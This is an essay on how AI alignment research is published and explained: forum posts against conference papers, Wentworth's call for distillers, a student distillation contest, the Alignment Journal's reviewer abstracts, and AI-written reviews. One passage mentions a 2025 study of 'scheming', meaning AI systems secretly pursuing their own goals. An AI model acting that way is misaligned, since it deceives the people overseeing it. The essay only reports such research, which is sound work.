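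Nanda later reviewed the experience on the forum. He wrote that peer review had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, though he gave most of the credit to his co-author Lawrence Chan, who did almost all the work of getting the paper through. The paper also made the research look more respectable and made it easier to cite. It passed 100 citations in under a year, but Nanda thinks a good share of those citations only use it to show that the field exists. He found the academic conventions tedious, and some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. He estimated that academic publication accounted for less than half of the benefit in drawing people into the field, and that going viral on Twitter did much more to make people aware of the work.

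Both sides can cite this case. The post gave readers the result five months before the paper, which then improved it in ways that the forum's comments apparently had not. But few forum posts contain research of this quality, and few authors have a collaborator like Lawrence Chan.

The hours people recorded in 2022 may also be out of date. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026), Raffel reports that coding agents can now produce workshop-quality papers with very little human help. He gave an agent a few earlier papers and a generic outline of the research process, and had a plausible submission after a few hours. Such an agent can surely fix margins and citation styles, so lack of time to learn LaTeX is no longer much of an excuse. The author still has to decide what the paper should claim and check that the claim is true.

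### Insularity

Transformer, a publication about AI, covered the dispute around the start of December 2025. Its article argues that safety researchers escaped the slowness of academia by building their own system of training, funding and publication, but lost outside scrutiny and public trust as a result. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funds much of the field the article criticises, and has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

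The article is fair to informal posts. It credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, quick, good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues. It also describes overworked reviewers who delegate their reviews to ChatGPT, a practice that ICML has condemned. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains why someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing.

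Most of the academic objections the article reports are about what forum users believe, so better prose would not answer them. LessWrong has long hosted claims that AIs will be "rational agents", or might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. The article calls these claims unsubstantiated, and cites Krueger's view that they lead some established researchers to think forum users are very confident and know very little. A good summary would make the claims easier for those researchers to find and reject. If the claims are right, they need better evidence or better arguments.

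A separate worry is groupthink. The article quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals), which warns that a small, tight-knit group of authors may read too much into their results. Clear writing would help indirectly by letting outsiders understand claims well enough to correct them.

Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, ignore the mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Clear writing doesn't prevent this, because the author also needs to search the earlier literature. Machine-learning conferences expect that search, but the forums leave it up to the author.

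## The case for giving the explaining to someone else

Neel Nanda's grokking post became a conference paper largely because a co-author did the work of getting it published. In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a similar division of labour for explanations. In *Call For Distillers*, he wrote that many technical alignment researchers are mediocre or worse at explaining their ideas to other people, and that even the good writers spend time explaining that would otherwise go into new results. One of his own recent posts had come out about two months after he worked out the rough mathematics, because it took that long to explain decently. He still didn't think the explanation was all that good, and he hadn't yet explained well why the result was interesting.

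Wentworth wanted other people to take over some of the explaining, and described two ways to do it. An independent distiller chooses published research and explains it. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about technical results, though for a wider audience than Wentworth had in mind. The hard part is inventing new examples and finding the intuitive story behind the mathematics. An adjunct distiller works with a particular researcher or team, as Mark Xu had done with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, and the main difficulty is finding someone to work with. Wentworth advised asking, since few people do and it works surprisingly often, or first explaining some of the researcher's public work as a sample.

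According to Olah and Carter, researchers often leave their better-developed ideas unpublished. The adjunct can also ask about these ideas, while an independent distiller has to reconstruct them from the text.

One commenter had given up on Vanessa Kosoy's posts about infra-Bayesianism, despite being interested in the subject, and noticed that enough other people were stuck for somebody to advertise a job explaining them. The commenter couldn't understand why the job was necessary, and doubted that anyone could come up with useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind. If the commenter is right, authors often leave out examples and intuitions that distillers then have to reinvent.

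### Objections to the job

Several commenters doubted that distilling is separate from research. Researchers also read things, get confused and slowly become less confused, but they may not write down how. Someone who sets out to explain a result may find a mistake in it, and that is original research. One of these commenters started in the field by writing unoriginal explanations for a few months, and called it a great way to learn. Another thought the idea of a distiller suits mathematics, where a theorem can be badly written and still be right. Much alignment work is a running argument between people with different assumptions, and it is harder to say how explaining such an argument would differ from joining in.

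A mathematician objected to expecting less of authors. Authors in arithmetic geometry have to explain themselves, while poor and incomplete explanations are standard in enumerative geometry. The mathematician admitted that accepting such explanations sometimes lets people move faster.

Some people also disliked the word "distillation". One commenter saw it as a private name for what other fields call writing, teaching and explaining. Another suggested "dilution", because they could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but readers then needed all the steps in between.

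The most practical objection was that distilling someone else's work could hurt the distiller's reputation. A commenter had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, crediting the original author, and thought most lay readers would prefer the new version. But academics might see such work as lazy or close to plagiarism, as if an artist had exhibited a copy of a Van Gogh. Citing the source protects distillers from a formal charge of plagiarism, but doesn't show that they can do original work. This matters most to the students Wentworth hoped to recruit, because they have no other work to point to.

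### The distillation contest

That spring, the effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, offered students money to try it. Its *Calling for Student Submissions* invited any university student to pick a text on AI alignment, say which parts needed explaining, and write a clearer explanation with a new example or application. Entrants could also propose their own solution to the text's problem. They could choose a text outside the recommended list, but the judges might not find it convoluted enough. The list included "AGI safety from first principles", which Hobbhahn had found useful to send to academics, so not everyone shared the organisers' view of which texts were confusing.

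The organiser received 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting duplicates and revisions. Two of the five judges, all of whom worked in alignment, scored each entry for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They also gave an overall mark without regard to these criteria, and could add as many points as they liked for an "X-factor" that the criteria did not cover.

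Some judges mark more strictly than others, so the organiser divided each score by that judge's average. A score of 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25, and so did a score of 75 from a judge who averaged 60. This corrects for strictness, but it penalises an entry in a strong batch, since each judge read only some of the entries. Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organiser ranked their adjusted scores, added each entry's two ranks, and gave the top prizes to the lowest totals.

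Adam Khoja of Berkeley won the first prize of $2,500 for explaining Wentworth's selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent that a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard won $1,250 for explaining a machine-learning paper about small changes to images that fool image classifiers. Another six prizes were worth $500 each and nine were worth $250 each, for a total of $9,000.

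Organising and judging the contest took about 130 to 150 hours, not counting the students' own time. The organiser worked about 60 to 80 of those hours, and other people worked about 70.

The organiser judged the contest mainly by the talent it found, and by this standard it did quite well for its cost. Most of the Berkeley entrants were new to the group, and some later joined its reading groups or came to its socials. Other people asked for the winners' details so they could invite them to events. Wentworth thought the overall winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

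Nobody measured whether readers understood the research better. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful, and a couple of other people said the same. A commenter on Wentworth's post had suggested an easy test, sitting next to someone from the intended audience while they read and think aloud. The judges could catch the subtle mistakes that one reader of the announcement worried about. But they couldn't replace this test, because they already knew the field and were badly placed to notice where a newcomer would get lost.

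Other projects followed. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, from the same year, offered a six-week course in groups of three or four. Participants would spend two weeks working out what makes a distillation useful, three weeks writing one, and the last week reviewing how it went. The organisers admitted they weren't sure what made a distillation great. One applicant thought the start was too theoretical and wanted to write something in the first week. AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI safety, advertised a four-day writing event in *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)*.

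### Why many distillations disappointed

Someone who later reviewed Wentworth's post described a wave of distillation projects. Some of the results were great, but many were "kinda meh", and the reviewer had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer's explanation was that distilling takes a lot of skill, but most of the people doing it were beginners who wrote distillations to learn. This was reasonable for each of them, but it made good distillations harder to find. A student who wins $250 for one explanation doesn't usually make a career of it, and the reviewer added that the contests and training programmes had produced distillations rather than the distillers Wentworth had called for.

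This is one person's impression, and nobody has rated a sample of distillations to check it. It matches Olah and Carter's warning about leaving this work to non-experts. A weak explanation is another obstacle for readers, so it adds to the research debt it was meant to reduce. Some of Wentworth's commenters had been more hopeful. One thought many people who weren't good enough to do very effective alignment research might do better as distillers.

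Asking experts to explain research takes time from their other work. The creator of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new safety research, wrote in a discussion of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that a full-time researcher probably did more good by doing research than by summarising everything.

Distill, the journal that Olah founded, had experienced editors, but in July 2021 it announced a one-year hiatus that it warned might last indefinitely (Distill, 2021). The editors were volunteers and struggled with burnout. The friction of running a journal kept them from the parts of scientific publishing that excited them, and they had become less sure that a journal was better than encouraging authors to self-publish. Distill's authors mostly presented their own research, with unusually good graphics and interactive diagrams, so it was not quite the service Wentworth wanted.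 But it shows how much skilled help a polished explanation can need. One forum member estimated, from what the staff had said, that each draft took 50 hours of senior people's time, and thought such a journal needed at least two full-time editors.

### Reviewer abstracts

A peer reviewer is an expert who has already read the paper closely. Readers normally get almost nothing from that reading, because the review is confidential and ends in a decision to accept or reject. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, plans to print a second abstract, written by one of the reviewers, beside the author's own. The editor chooses the reviewer, who may reuse anything from the review process, including the other reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

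The editors want "the abstract a potential reader would most want to read" before starting the paper. It should summarise the contents, give the caveats, strengths, weaknesses and implications, relate the paper to earlier work, and help readers judge whether the paper is worth their time, all in a suggested 150 to 500 words. Reviewers are supposed to describe specific problems instead of calling something weak, and to leave the overall verdict to readers. Authors don't have to endorse the result, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't get a change they want.

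The founders tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered one reviewer per accepted paper $100 to write the abstract, on top of $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one. Authors and reviewers had very few arguments, though the founders had expected them. For the journal, they proposed paying $300 per abstract. The review would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if it was excellent, and another $100 for each week it arrived before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who submitted an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early and wrote the abstract would earn $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

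Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", one of the ODYSSEY papers, is about updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory acts on the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. In the abstract, Demski describes the paper as a new attempt to prove that an agent following the theory would choose that same theory, then lists the formalisms that inspired the attempt. The abstract is accurate, but it mostly helps people who know those formalisms.

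The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, wrote several times as much. He starts with an idea that Demski's abstract leaves out, which is that a decision problem is unfair if it penalises a decision procedure for anything except the decisions it makes. Herrmann thinks Demski's formal definition of fairness may matter more than the theorems. He then explains the two main results in words. In certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself, and under further conditions this trust is justified. He warns that the formalism is dense, that the theorems need strong assumptions, and that people hoping for surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. Finally, he says who should read the paper.

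This is much more useful than most author-written summaries, partly because few authors would call their own proofs anticlimactic. But it is one of only three examples the journal's founders picked to show the idea at its best.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that the journal was open for submissions. By then they had renamed reviewer abstracts "review summaries". That day the journal listed four papers under review and none published. Those papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

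Even if the Alignment Journal succeeds, it will cover only a small part of what appears on the forums. Its editors want mainly theoretical work, and nearly every submission must already be on arXiv or a similar server, so most forum writers would first have to do the conversion work that David Manheim recorded. A post that nobody submits gets no reviewer abstract. But the editors will accept work that explains or combines existing results if it offers real insight. This would give a good distiller a peer-reviewed publication, which addresses the worry about looking unoriginal and provides some of the recognition that Olah and Carter said was missing.

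### Explanations written by AI

Readers can now ask a language model to explain a post instead of waiting for a student or reviewer to do it. They can also ask the model for a simpler example, which a written distillation can't provide on request.

LessWrong tried a version of this in November 2024 with the glossary tool described in *JargonBot Beta Test*. When an author with at least 100 karma, the site's reputation points, saves a draft, a language model picks out terms that readers might not know, drafts an explanation of each, and guesses which ones are worth including. Readers see an explanation only if the author has approved it, with or without edits. This takes the author far less time than writing a glossary, and someone who knows what the terms mean still checks the text. A glossary doesn't summarize the post's main point, though, and some users didn't want AI-written text on the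 site, including one who asked for a setting to hide all of it.

The best recent evidence on how well models understand research comes from peer review. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. According to the Alignment Journal, survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine quality measures, including finding technical errors. Of the reviewers, 46.6% said that the AI had caught problems humans would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said that it had missed things humans would catch. The AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper. They were sometimes wordy or mistaken about what a paper said, and they were poor at judging novelty and significance, which is a large part of what a reviewer abstract is for.

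Newer results are better for AI reviewers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good, and found the AI reviews superior on every measure they could construct. They also cite two other recent comparisons, which disagree with each other. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in a medical journal raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI's on five of seven criteria.

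Mistakes are harder to catch in a summary than in a review. Authors and editors know the paper and can ignore a mistaken criticism, but someone who reads a summary instead of the paper has no way to spot the mistake. Still, it is hard to review a paper well without understanding it, and a model that can review well can probably write a decent reviewer abstract. The Alignment Journal tentatively plans to let reviewers use AI freely if they disclose it and take responsibility for what they submit, so models may draft many of these abstracts anyway.

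This weakens the case for asking beginners to explain research for other people's benefit, although writing explanations is still a good way for them to learn. It also leaves the author much less work. Someone who won't spend two hours writing a summary may be willing to spend five minutes correcting one before the post goes up.
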